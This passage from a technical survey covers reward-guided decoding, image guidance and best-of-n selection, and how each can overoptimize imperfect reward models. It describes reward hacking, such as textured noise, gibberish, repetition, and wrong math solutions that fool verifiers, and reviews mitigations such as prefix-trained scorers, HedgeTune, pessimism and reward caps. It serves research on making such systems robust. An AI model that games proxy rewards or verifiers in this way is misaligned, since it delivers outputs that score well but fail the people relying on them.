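The aesthetic score tends to favour highly stylised pictures that drift from the prompt. CLIPScore instead rewards pictures that contain what the prompt names, even when they look worse. The known sign of reward hacking with PickScore is the textured noise that *Spectral Evolution Search* reported. Steering towards small files produces plain backgrounds with little detail.

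There are fewer descriptions of images over-steered on HPSv2 and ImageReward, and the evidence of exploitation is mostly numerical. Over-steering on these two rewards may be harder to see, or researchers may have looked less closely. Gradient methods seem more likely to leave texture-like noise, while selection usually picks an ordinary picture of the wrong kind. In Jain and colleagues' test with the aesthetic score, however, repeated selection alone visibly damaged the images.

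*Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) acknowledges that its search could produce adversarial examples against verifiers and suggests using those examples to train more robust verifiers.

### Who judged the pictures

Claims to have avoided overoptimization rest mostly on held-out reward models. Kim, Kim and Park used HPSv2, ImageReward and the two diversity measures. To check whether the scores matched human preferences, they showed sample images for six kinds of prompt, which lets readers judge for themselves but doesn't measure the agreement. Singhal and colleagues used GenEval, which is independent of preference data but tests only objects and their arrangement.

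Ma and colleagues used Gemini in place of human raters to grade images on five criteria. Most of the apparent improvement from search with the average rank was in the criteria that are hardest to verify. After 64 search iterations with FLUX.1-dev, originality had risen by 7.8 points, emotional resonance by 5.4, accuracy to the prompt by 4.5 and visual quality by only 0.6, while consistency hadn't changed.

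Kim, Gouk and Hospedales had sixteen participants make 800 blind rankings of images from three methods. Null-TTA came first in 42.2%, noise optimisation in 30.9% and DAS in 26.9%. The participants therefore slightly preferred noise optimisation to DAS, although noise optimisation had a far lower ImageReward score in the PickScore experiment. Either ImageReward scores exaggerate the damage from noise optimisation, or the participants overlooked mismatches with the prompt that ImageReward penalises. The survey included no unsteered images, so it can't show whether any of the three methods improved on the base model.

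## Reward-guided decoding one token at a time

A language model gives no estimate of its finished answer, so a reward-guided decoder has to score each candidate word from the text written so far, called the prefix. Many known failures of this guidance seem to start with that scoring.

### Adding a reward to each token's log-probability

The simplest method comes from Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*. At each step the decoder takes the $k$ most likely next tokens, appends each one to the prefix and runs a reward model on the result. It then adds the weighted reward to the token's log-probability:

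$$\text{score}(v) = \log p(v\mid x,y_{<t}) + \lambda\, s(x,y_{<t},v)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, $v$ is the candidate token and $s$ is the prefix score. The reward weight $\lambda$ is the guidance strength. A greedy decoder picks the token with the highest score, while a stochastic decoder samples each token with probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

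Suppose an answer so far reads "To remove the stain, you should", and the decoder considers three tokens:

| Token | Probability | Prefix score | Total at $\lambda=0.5$ | Total at $\lambda=1$ | Total at $\lambda=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wash | 0.6 | 0 | **−0.51** | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| soak | 0.3 | 1 | −0.70 | **−0.20** | 1.80 |
| blot | 0.1 | 1.5 | −1.55 | −0.80 | **2.20** |

The greedy choice moves from "wash" to "soak" to "blot" as the weight rises. If the reward model had overrated "blot" by half a point, correcting the error would not change the choice at $\lambda = 1$, but at $\lambda = 3$ it would lower the total for "blot" to 0.70 and "soak" would win. A larger weight therefore makes the decoder more sensitive to small errors in the prefix score. An error that affects all candidates equally does not change the choice, because only the differences between them matter.

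### What the exact rule requires

The tilted distribution gives each complete text $y$ a weight of $p(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)}$. To sample from it one token at a time, a decoder would need

$$p_\lambda(v\mid x,y_{<t}) \propto p(v\mid x,y_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(x,y)}\mid x,y_{<t},v\big]$$

The expectation runs over every way the base model might continue after $v$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 more tokens to write, there are about $10^{94}$ continuations. The exact prefix score is the logarithm of that expectation, divided by $\lambda$, which is the same value function that tree sampling estimates for images. Since nobody can compute this score by enumeration, researchers train networks to approximate it or substitute something that takes less compute.

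Some algebra shows what a substitute costs. Subtracting the old prefix's score from every candidate's score leaves the choice unchanged, so each step effectively rewards the change in $s$. Over a whole text these changes add up to the final score minus the starting one. If $s$ equals $r$ on complete texts, and the decoder considers the whole vocabulary, it produces $y$ with probability proportional to

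$$\frac{p(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{\prod_t Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[e^{\lambda(s(x,y_{<t},v)-s(x,y_{<t}))}\big]$$

The numerator is exactly the tilted weight, so all the error comes from the denominator, which differs between texts unless the prefix scores are consistent with each other. With the true value function, every $Z_t$ equals 1 and the decoder samples from the target distribution. With any other scorer, the final text can receive the right reward and still be sampled far too often or too rarely.

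### Where the prefix score comes from

ARGS scores unfinished responses with an ordinary reward model trained on complete ones. This requires no extra training, but it takes one reward-model call per candidate token.

Deng and Raffel's Reward-Augmented Decoding (2023) trains a separate model to score prefixes. Rashid's *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (2026) describes this training as distilling a full-text reward model with a squared loss summed over positions. A squared loss trains a network to predict an average, so the scorer learns roughly the average final reward of training texts that share the prefix. The scorer processes text only from left to right, which lets the decoder reuse earlier computation.

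Controlled Decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues (2024), averages the reward over the base model's own continuations instead. The base model completes many prefixes, a full-text reward model scores the results, and a network learns to predict the score from the prefix. This is closer to the exact rule because it uses the right distribution over continuations, but it averages $r$ rather than $e^{\lambda r}$. Rashid notes that the network also needs retraining for each new base model.

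Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, build the reward model as a second language model, $\pi_r$. The reward of a response is its log-probability under $\pi_r$, which is a sum with one term per token. They train $\pi_r$ on the usual comparisons between complete responses, then sample each token with probability proportional to

$$p(v\mid x,y_{<t})\;\pi_r(v\mid x,y_{<t})^{\lambda}$$

One pass through $\pi_r$ scores the whole vocabulary. Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can be written in this form, as a log-probability, up to a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect comparisons. But the proof concerns complete texts, and decoding one token at a time still leaves out the effect of later tokens, as in text classifier-free guidance.

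$\pi_r$ also differs from the exact rule in how it weights continuations. The exact rule weights each continuation by how likely the base model is to write it. If $\pi_r$ fitted the reward perfectly on every possible text, its next-token probabilities would instead add up $e^{r}$ over all continuations, giving gibberish the same weight as sensible prose. In practice, $\pi_r$ starts from a fine-tuned language model, which probably keeps it from giving gibberish much weight.

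### Does a full-text reward model know anything about prefixes?

The comparison loss used to train reward models is computed only on complete responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that it therefore leaves prefix scores undetermined. They write the reward of a text as a sum of token rewards. Training determines the total for each complete response, but many different sets of token rewards give the same total. In their extreme example, every token has zero reward except the last, which has the full reward. That model ranks complete responses perfectly, but it would not guide decoding until the final token.

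The theorem shows what the loss permits, but trained networks may do much better. Prefixes are ordinary text and often resemble short complete responses, so a network might generalise to them reasonably well.

Rashid tested this with 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, some of them cut short. Two people chose the summary in each pair that was more likely to lead to a good completion. A full-text reward model agreed with them on 80% of pairs of whole summaries, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of pairs cut to 25%, 50% and 75% of their length, where chance agreement is 50%. Each length had only about ten pairs, and fewer after ties were removed, so these figures are rough.

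In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons between assistant responses. A reward model scored the opening of the preferred response above that of the rejected one 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. Their ideal of 100% is too demanding, because the first five tokens often don't show which response is better. Even after training on such openings, their largest reward model reached only 64.7% at 50 tokens.

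They also asked GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models, to judge the openings in place of people. Full-text reward models agreed with these judgements more than 65% of the time at every length. Together, the results suggest that prefix scores carry a weak signal and are not arbitrary.

A weak signal can still make responses worse. Xu and colleagues compared ARGS and GenARM on the same 7-billion-parameter base model, using scorers of about the same size trained on the same preference dataset. GPT-4 preferred GenARM's responses in 65% of comparisons and ARGS's in 26%. Against DPO, a standard method that fine-tunes the language model on preferences, GenARM won 48% of comparisons and lost 45%, while ARGS won 24% and lost 71%.

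### Training the scorer on prefixes

As a remedy, Rashid and colleagues proposed in 2024 cutting both responses in each training pair at every length and training the reward model to prefer the opening of the better response. They call the resulting decoder PARGS. With enough data, the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that the first prefix belongs to the winning response. They proved that each token's probability is proportional to a ratio of two tilted distributions, one over texts of the current length and one over texts one token shorter. The decoder therefore doesn't follow any single tilted distribution over complete texts.

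On Reddit summaries, PARGS averaged 2.36 under a full-text reward model, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and −0.11 for ordinary sampling. On HH-RLHF dialogue, PARGS averaged −0.88 and ARGS −0.97, a difference that was not statistically significant. Controlled Decoding scored below ARGS on both tasks even though its scorer is trained on prefixes, so matching the scorer's training to its use is evidently not enough to ensure better results.

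Rashid steered English-to-German translation and measured BLEU, which counts overlap with a reference translation and doesn't depend on a reward model. Greedy decoding without a reward scored 31.7. ARGS lowered this to 29.4 and a greedy version of PARGS raised it to 33.2, though the spread was about 3.5 points in each case.

### Average continuation or best continuation

In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) proved that scorers like those of Controlled Decoding and their own PARGS can give a higher score to an opening that leads only to worse responses.

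PARGS can steer the decoder away from the best response if that response shares its opening with two poor ones, while a middling response begins differently. Suppose the training data contain three comparisons, in which the best response beats the middling one and the middling one beats each poor one. The shared opening wins one of the three, so PARGS learns a winning probability of 1/3 for it and scores it 0.69 points below the middling response's opening.

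Suppose one opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. Controlled Decoding favors the second because its average reward is higher (4 versus 0), even though only the first can lead to a 6.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the target. At $\lambda = 1$, the exact value of the risky opening is $\log(0.5e^6+0.5e^{-6}) \approx 5.3$, so the tilted distribution favours it. When $\lambda$ is below about 0.34, the tilted distribution favours the safe opening, as Controlled Decoding does. The average reward is the limit of the exact value as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and becomes a worse substitute for it as guidance gets stronger.

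FaRMA, the method Rashid and colleagues proposed in response, goes to the other limit and scores a prefix by its best continuation. They train the scorer to satisfy

$$V(y_{\le t}) = \max_{v} V(y_{\le t},v)$$

for unfinished text, while comparisons between complete responses fix the scores at the end. A single pass scores every possible next token, which cut the time to generate a set of summaries from 32 minutes with ARGS to 5. FaRMA also had a higher average reward, 2.05 against 1.46.

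The best-continuation rule looks risky if the reward has errors. It doesn't account for how unlikely a continuation is, so one overrated string would raise the value of every prefix that could lead to it. Reinforcement learning has produced gibberish that a leading reward model scores far above good answers. Taking the maximum of noisy estimates over a whole vocabulary also tends to select an overestimate. The rule itself does nothing to avoid overrated strings, though training on prefixes of human-preferred responses probably keeps FaRMA away from the worst of them.

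This risk did not prevent a large improvement on mathematics. Rashid used FaRMA to steer a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 68.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 29.4% to 43.4% on the harder MATH-500. Correct answers are as close to true reward as experiments get, so these results show that a learned prefix score can steer a frozen model towards better text.

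### Adapting outcome reward models to partial solutions

In research on reasoning, an outcome reward model scores complete solutions and a process reward model scores intermediate steps. Xie and colleagues' method, SP-PRM, converts the first into the second. Like PARGS, it trains on truncated pairs, but it cuts each pair at a few random points instead of at every token.

They first required score consistency, meaning that if one complete response outscores another, each of its prefixes should too. This can't work if applied strictly. For example, if responses AB, CD and AE have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, opening A must score at least as high as C because AB beats CD, but C must score at least as high as A because CD beats AE. The two openings therefore have to tie, and the decoder can't use their scores to choose between them.

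SP-PRM handles such conflicts with a second, full-text reward model. It discards a truncated pair if that model scores the opening of the losing response higher, and gives more weight to pairs whose scores differ clearly. Without this filter, a decoder's recipe for scrambled eggs with tomatoes ended with "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." With ARGS-style decoding on a 3-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 rated the unfiltered version's responses better than or equal to unguided ones 46% of the time, compared with 57% for the filtered version.

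Xie and colleagues also varied how much text the model writes between scores. Token-level beam search keeps the best-scoring tokens among several proposals, and chunk-level beam search does the same with longer blocks. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for two model sizes:

| Decoder | 1B model, outcome scorer | 1B model, SP-PRM | 3B model, outcome scorer | 3B model, SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
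| ARGS | 45.5% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 61.0% |
| Token-level beam search | 54.5% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| Chunk-level beam search | 57.5% | 61.0% | 65.5% | 68.0% |

Without reward guidance, the two models' accuracy was 54.0% and 61.5%. ARGS with an outcome scorer made both models worse, and the better scorer only returned them to roughly their original accuracy. Longer blocks helped with either scorer. With longer blocks, the reward model scores more text at once and makes fewer choices where an error can occur, while the language model generates the text within each block as usual.

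Block-level steering can reduce variety, however. Rashid tested CARDS, which samples short segments and rejects those that score too low. On HH-RLHF, it had the highest average reward of the methods that leave the language model frozen, 1.92 against 1.18 without guidance. But ten responses to the same prompt were nearly identical, with an average ROUGE-L overlap of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 without guidance. One CARDS response to a question about how to be morally good turned into a passage about an HIV protein.

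### How far the comparison with image classifiers goes

ARGS scores partial responses with a reward model trained on complete ones, much like an image sampler that guides noisy images with a classifier trained on clean ones. The remedy is also similar. PARGS trains its reward model on truncated responses, giving each the label of the complete response, and Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noisy images with the labels of the clean ones.

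The mismatch seems milder in text than in images. A classifier trained on clean images dropped to chance accuracy early in the noising process, while reward models trained on full responses can still rank prefixes to some degree. The words in a prefix also appear unchanged in the finished response, whereas noise alters every pixel.

In text decoding, the closest equivalent of the estimated finished image is a trial continuation. Transfer-Q, one of the methods Xu and colleagues tested, writes 20 more tokens after each of ten candidates and scores the results. Unlike the estimated image, which is a blurry average, these continuations are real text, but most are still unfinished. Transfer-Q took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with 8 seconds for ARGS, and GPT-4 preferred Transfer-Q's responses to DPO's only 31% of the time.

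The comparison does not extend to gradients. Training on noisy images helps an image classifier partly by smoothing it. Truncating text does not smooth a reward model, but the decoder doesn't need smoothing because it compares the scores of whole tokens instead of following a gradient. Since the language model also proposes every candidate token, an adversarial pattern made of tiny changes has no direct counterpart in text decoding.

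A decoder that picks a bad token because of a bad prefix score has to continue from that token, while an image sampler can repair an early mistake because every later step updates the whole image.

### Raising the reward weight

On HH-RLHF, Khanov and colleagues varied the reward weight with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. As the weight increased, average reward rose and then fell. At their chosen weight of 1.5, it was 6.87, compared with 5.73 for greedy decoding without a reward. These figures measure proxy reward, because the same reward model guided decoding and scored the output.

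Guidance generally raised their diversity measure, which falls when short phrases repeat. At the chosen weight, it rose from 0.62 to 0.67. Coherence, the similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the response, did not drop at weights of 0.5 and 1 but fell when the weight was too large. Individual responses could still be very repetitive. At a weight of 1.5, an answer about winter gloves contained seven sentences beginning "They are also". Greedy decoding had produced only a question about what a winter glove was, so the repetitive answer was arguably still an improvement.

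GPT-4 evaluated ARGS only at the chosen setting, not at the larger weights where reward and coherence fell. It rated ARGS as good as greedy decoding or better in 64% of comparisons.

Xu and colleagues found a much lower limit with other models. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions that call for longer responses, ARGS produced gibberish at a weight of 1.5. They searched for the largest weight that avoided this and settled on 0.4. The two limits aren't directly comparable, because doubling a reward model's scores has the same effect as doubling the weight. But even at 0.4, ARGS often began producing gibberish as its responses got longer, which suggests that damage accumulates.

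Rashid gives the only numerical sweeps, both on Reddit summaries. A different full-text reward model graded the results, though it may share blind spots with the steering model. PARGS and FaRMA ran on different base models, so only changes within a column are meaningful:

| Weight | PARGS, 5 candidates | PARGS, 10 candidates | PARGS, 15 candidates | FaRMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.61 | 1.33 |
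| 1.0 | 3.31 | 3.35 | 1.04 | 1.77 |
| 1.5 | 3.65 | 3.88 | 2.07 | 2.11 |
| 2.0 | 3.72 | 3.88 | 2.21 | 2.10 |
| 2.5 | 2.20 | 2.65 | 2.88 | not tested |

With 5 or 10 candidates, the reward dropped by more than a point between weights of 2.0 and 2.5. Rashid writes that the reward falls at 2.5 for every number of candidates, but with 15 candidates it was still rising. FaRMA's reward levelled off without a clear fall. For PARGS, the overlap between summaries, measured by ROUGE-L, hardly changed up to a weight of 2.0. With 10 candidates, it stayed between 0.26 and 0.28. Rashid gives no diversity figures for 2.5, where the reward had dropped with 5 or 10 candidates.

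Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge GenARM over a range of weights that traded helpfulness against harmlessness. As the weight on one reward rose, the weight on the other fell, so the results don't show what happens when guidance as a whole gets stronger.

### Unreliable prefix scores or an exploited reward?

A decoder can fail through sampler error, where its prefix scores don't predict the final reward, or through reward hacking, where the reward model scores the finished text too highly. Scoring the finished responses with the reward model used for steering helps to tell the two apart. If stronger guidance lowers that score, the decoder is failing to raise the reward it is meant to raise, which points to sampler error.

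By this test, the decline in ARGS is mainly sampler error, because its steering model gave the finished text lower scores at large weights. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a large weight favours short-term reward and makes the whole response worse. The GSM8K result also supports sampler error, because ARGS lowered the average reward along with the accuracy. For the 1-billion-parameter model, reward fell from −2.45 to −3.82.

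Random error in the prefix scores could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose each candidate's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. Among ten candidates, the luckiest gains about 1.5 points on average. At a weight of 1.5, that multiplies its odds by about 10, enough to beat a much more natural word. A token-level decoder risks such an error at every word, while best-of-n risks it once per response. After a few odd choices, the prefix no longer resembles the reward model's training text, which probably makes the next scores less accurate. This would explain why long responses turn into gibberish even when no one has found an input that the reward model scores very highly.

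The drop in Rashid's PARGS sweep is harder to classify. One model steered decoding and another graded the summaries, and Rashid doesn't report the steering model's scores, so decoding may have exploited that model or simply produced incoherent summaries. The repetitive recipe from the unfiltered SP-PRM scorer is similarly ambiguous.

Reward hacking on finished text is still possible. The reward model in ARGS matched human choices between complete responses only 74.6% of the time, which leaves many errors to exploit. Accurate prefix scores would help a decoder find those errors, just as a more exact sampler can do more harm when its target is bad. Better prefix scorers could therefore replace failures caused by misscored prefixes with reward hacking.

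The published sweeps can't show whether that happens, because none of these papers measured true reward, whether by human ratings, correct answers or even GPT-4's judgement, while raising the overall reward weight. GSM8K would suit such an experiment because accuracy is easy to check. An experimenter could run FaRMA or SP-PRM at ever larger weights and see whether the reward score of the finished solutions keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall.

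## Best-of-n selection and verifier-guided search

Best-of-n avoids the main weakness of token-by-token decoding because the reward model scores only finished answers, the kind of text it was trained on. The method selects among answers generated by the base model, without using gradients or an approximate sampler. If true reward falls as the number of candidates grows, the reward model's errors are therefore almost certainly the cause.

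### The winner's curse

Suppose the true reward of a model's answers has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent normal error of the same size. The answer that the reward model scores highest out of 100 then beats the average answer by about 3.5 points of proxy reward but only 1.8 points of true reward. The difference is error, because picking the highest score favors answers that the reward model overestimates, an effect known as the winner's curse.

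The curse alone doesn't make more search harmful. With 10 candidates the true gain is 1.1 points, so searching through 100 still finds a better answer, even though its score is more inflated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If true reward $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and normal with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

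A higher proxy reward therefore always predicts a higher true reward, so the true reward can fall only with the heavy-tailed or dependent errors described earlier. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect that reward models fail on answers unlike their training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training comparisons, so the reward model learns to reward length without limit. A search through many candidates then finds answers that are too long.

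### A gold model in place of people

Human ratings were too expensive for a detailed measurement, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels, then ran best-of-n with each proxy and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

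With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where the divergence comes from the usual best-of-n formula, the gold reward followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ the damage from overoptimization. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it accurately predicted the results of a later experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, and larger proxies did better. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

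The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The decline is slow in $n$ because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. If the peak were at 5 nats, best-of-n would reach it at about 400 candidates. It would have lost about 17% of its peak gain at 60,000 candidates, and would need over a billion to lose all of it. An experimenter who stops at a few hundred candidates could easily miss the decline.

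Making the language model larger had little effect on overoptimization. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Reinforcement learning on the same proxies needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimize.

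The gold model is a stand-in for people. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labelled its training data, but not how far those labels differ from what people want.

### Wrong solutions that score well

Mathematics problems avoid that gap because their answers are easy to check. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and trained a verifier to predict whether a solution is correct. To train it, they used a language model to write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution by its final answer alone. At test time, the verifier ranked new solutions and the system returned the top one.

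Cobbe and colleagues found that with a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose as the number of candidates grew to 400 and then began to fall. They suggest that the search had started to find adversarial solutions that fooled the verifier. They also found that a small verifier worked well with a much larger generator, and took this as a sign that verifiers often rely on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning. Such cues can separate typical good solutions from typical bad ones but still fail on the highest-scoring solution out of a thousand.

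Unlike in image guidance, no gradient shaped the winning solutions, and the language model wrote each of them unaided. An adversarial input can therefore be an ordinary-looking wrong solution that appears once in several hundred attempts, not only a strange pattern far from the generator's usual output.

### How much search the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the possible responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of them suit any given prompt. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

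$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about the others. At best, a method can pick the best response it has information about, and the best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Moving more than about $\log(pM)$ nats from the base model therefore can't help.

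To test the rule, they had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts. The highest gold reward that each proxy reached grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of labeled pairs. This quantity rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 pairs.

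The exact form is less certain. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ 99.0%, a difference too small to distinguish them. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted that proxy slightly better. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the two larger proxies better in the tests.

The theory also predicts that response quality levels off with more search rather than falling. A scorer that correctly estimated each response's expected reward from the comparisons would give unseen responses an average score, so extra search would do no harm. Real reward models extrapolate to unseen responses, which makes them useful on new prompts but also lets them badly overrate some responses.

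### One turning point or several

For best-of-n, the hacking threshold of Khalaf and colleagues, beyond which true reward only gets worse, is a number of candidates. Their main theorem has the title "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but its conclusion is weaker. It states that as guidance gets stronger, average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. That leaves four possibilities:

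- true reward keeps improving
- it improves and then declines, which is reward hacking
- it declines and then improves, which they call reward grokking
- it declines from the start.

Nothing in the theorem makes the second pattern inevitable. Which one occurs depends on how true reward varies with proxy reward.

The theorem is also too general as stated, because it allows any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose true reward is 1 for answers in the bottom 40% by proxy score, 0 from there to the 99th percentile, 1 from the 99th to the 99.99th, and 0 above that. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of

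$$0.4^n + 0.9999^n - 0.99^n$$

True reward is 0.41 with one candidate, falls to 0.09 with 10, rises to 0.90 with 1,000 and falls to almost 0 with 100,000, so it has two turning points. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if true reward itself has at most one turning point as the proxy percentile increases. That may be a reasonable assumption for many reward models, and Gao and colleagues measured curves with a single peak, but experimenters have to check it.

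### Choosing where to stop

If the curve has a single peak, the remaining problem is to find it. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true reward scores. It converts each proxy score to a percentile $u$, estimates the true reward $r_t(u)$ at that percentile, and solves for the number of candidates at which true reward stops improving:

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

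The factor multiplying $r_t(u)$ is the rate at which the chance of returning an answer at percentile $u$ changes as $n$ grows. It is negative below $u = e^{-1/n}$ and positive above. At $n = 50$ the boundary is the 98th percentile, so adding candidates helps only if the answers above it are better on average, weighted by the size of this factor, than those below.

The need for true-reward scores limits the method. Khalaf and colleagues propose calibrating once with a language model judge or a reward model that needs too much compute for regular use, but either one is another proxy with its own errors. The calibration also gives one setting for a whole set of prompts, although the best number of candidates probably differs between them. Because the algorithm searches for a zero slope, it could stop at the wrong place if the curve has several turning points.

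HedgeTune can also set the strength of two softer versions of best-of-n. One is soft best-of-n, which picks one of the $n$ answers with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. At $\lambda = 0$ every answer is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Best-of-Poisson randomises the number of candidates in best-of-n. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and uses the result as n. When proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence exceeds that of a tilted distribution with the same average reward by at most 0.007 nats. Converting rewards to percentiles makes them uniform, but also removes the large reward gaps that let a rare exploit dominate an ordinary tilted distribution. Best-of-Poisson therefore closely matches a tilt by percentile, which may be very different from a tilt by the original reward.

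Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods with an artificial error. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and used a reward model's scores as the proxy. They set true reward equal to the proxy except among the top-scoring summaries, where true reward fell as the proxy rose. Even when this reversal covered only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with around 50 or more candidates.

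A more realistic test used small proxies trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. The proxies were then used to select among up to 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In runs where true reward rose and then fell, tuning found the peak for all three methods. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which means ignoring the proxy.

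### Coverage and pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any selection method can do with an imperfect reward model. Their answer depends on coverage, a measure of how readily the base model produces good answers. For an ideal answer distribution $\pi^*$ it is

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

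If a problem has one correct solution and the base model writes it 5% of the time, then $C = 1/0.05 = 20$. A smaller $C$ is better. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's answers. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method falls short of the ideal by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$.

For best-of-n, the shortfall is at most the sum of two terms. The first is roughly proportional to $C/n$ and shrinks because a good answer is more likely to appear among more candidates. The second, $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, grows with $n$. Best-of-n can make any answer at most $n$ times as likely as before, so the mean squared error on its selected answers is at most $n\varepsilon^2$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the second term is 0.2 at four candidates. At 100 candidates it reaches 1, which is already the largest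 possible shortfall, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which performance falls at about the rate of the second term, because a growing bound alone doesn't prove a decline. These are worst cases, in which the reward model's errors are concentrated on rare answers. The same average error would do much less damage if it were spread evenly.

Their remedy follows the principle of pessimism, which means distrusting high scores where the reward model has little evidence. It aims at the distribution

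$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-c}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, $\beta$ sets the caution and the cutoff $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's weight grows in proportion to its lead over the cutoff instead of exponentially. In the earlier example with one rare exploit, a tilt that raised ordinary outputs to a mean of 1.25 gave the exploit half the probability. With $c = 0$, the pessimistic rule raises them to the same mean and gives the exploit about 0.2%.

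The method draws up to $n$ candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. With $\beta$ fixed, extra candidates only make the sampling more accurate, so performance stays above a guaranteed minimum however large $n$ becomes. This guarantee depends on choosing $\beta$ well, which again requires some knowledge of the reward model's error.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with the model's ordinary answers, using up to 8,192 candidates:

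| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Only the weakest reward model made GSM8K answers worse than no selection. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n still raised GSM8K accuracy by 12–13% with very many candidates. Pessimism clearly helped with OASST, but most of the other differences were within the margins of error, which were about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 points on MATH.

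The comparison also favours pessimism, because pessimism used its best $\beta$ while best-of-n had to use all 8,192 candidates rather than its best number. Huang and colleagues note that their theory predicts little advantage for pessimism when answers are simply right or wrong, since a well-tuned best-of-n is then already close to optimal.

A simpler safeguard is to cap the reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* limits it to a range from 0 to $B$, so at reward weight $\lambda$ the reward can change the relative probability of two outputs by a factor of at most $e^{\lambda B}$. Its ideal reward gives $B$ to every answer above a threshold and 0 to those below, so an exploit scores no higher than a good answer. Answers above the threshold would tie, and best-of-n would choose among them at random.

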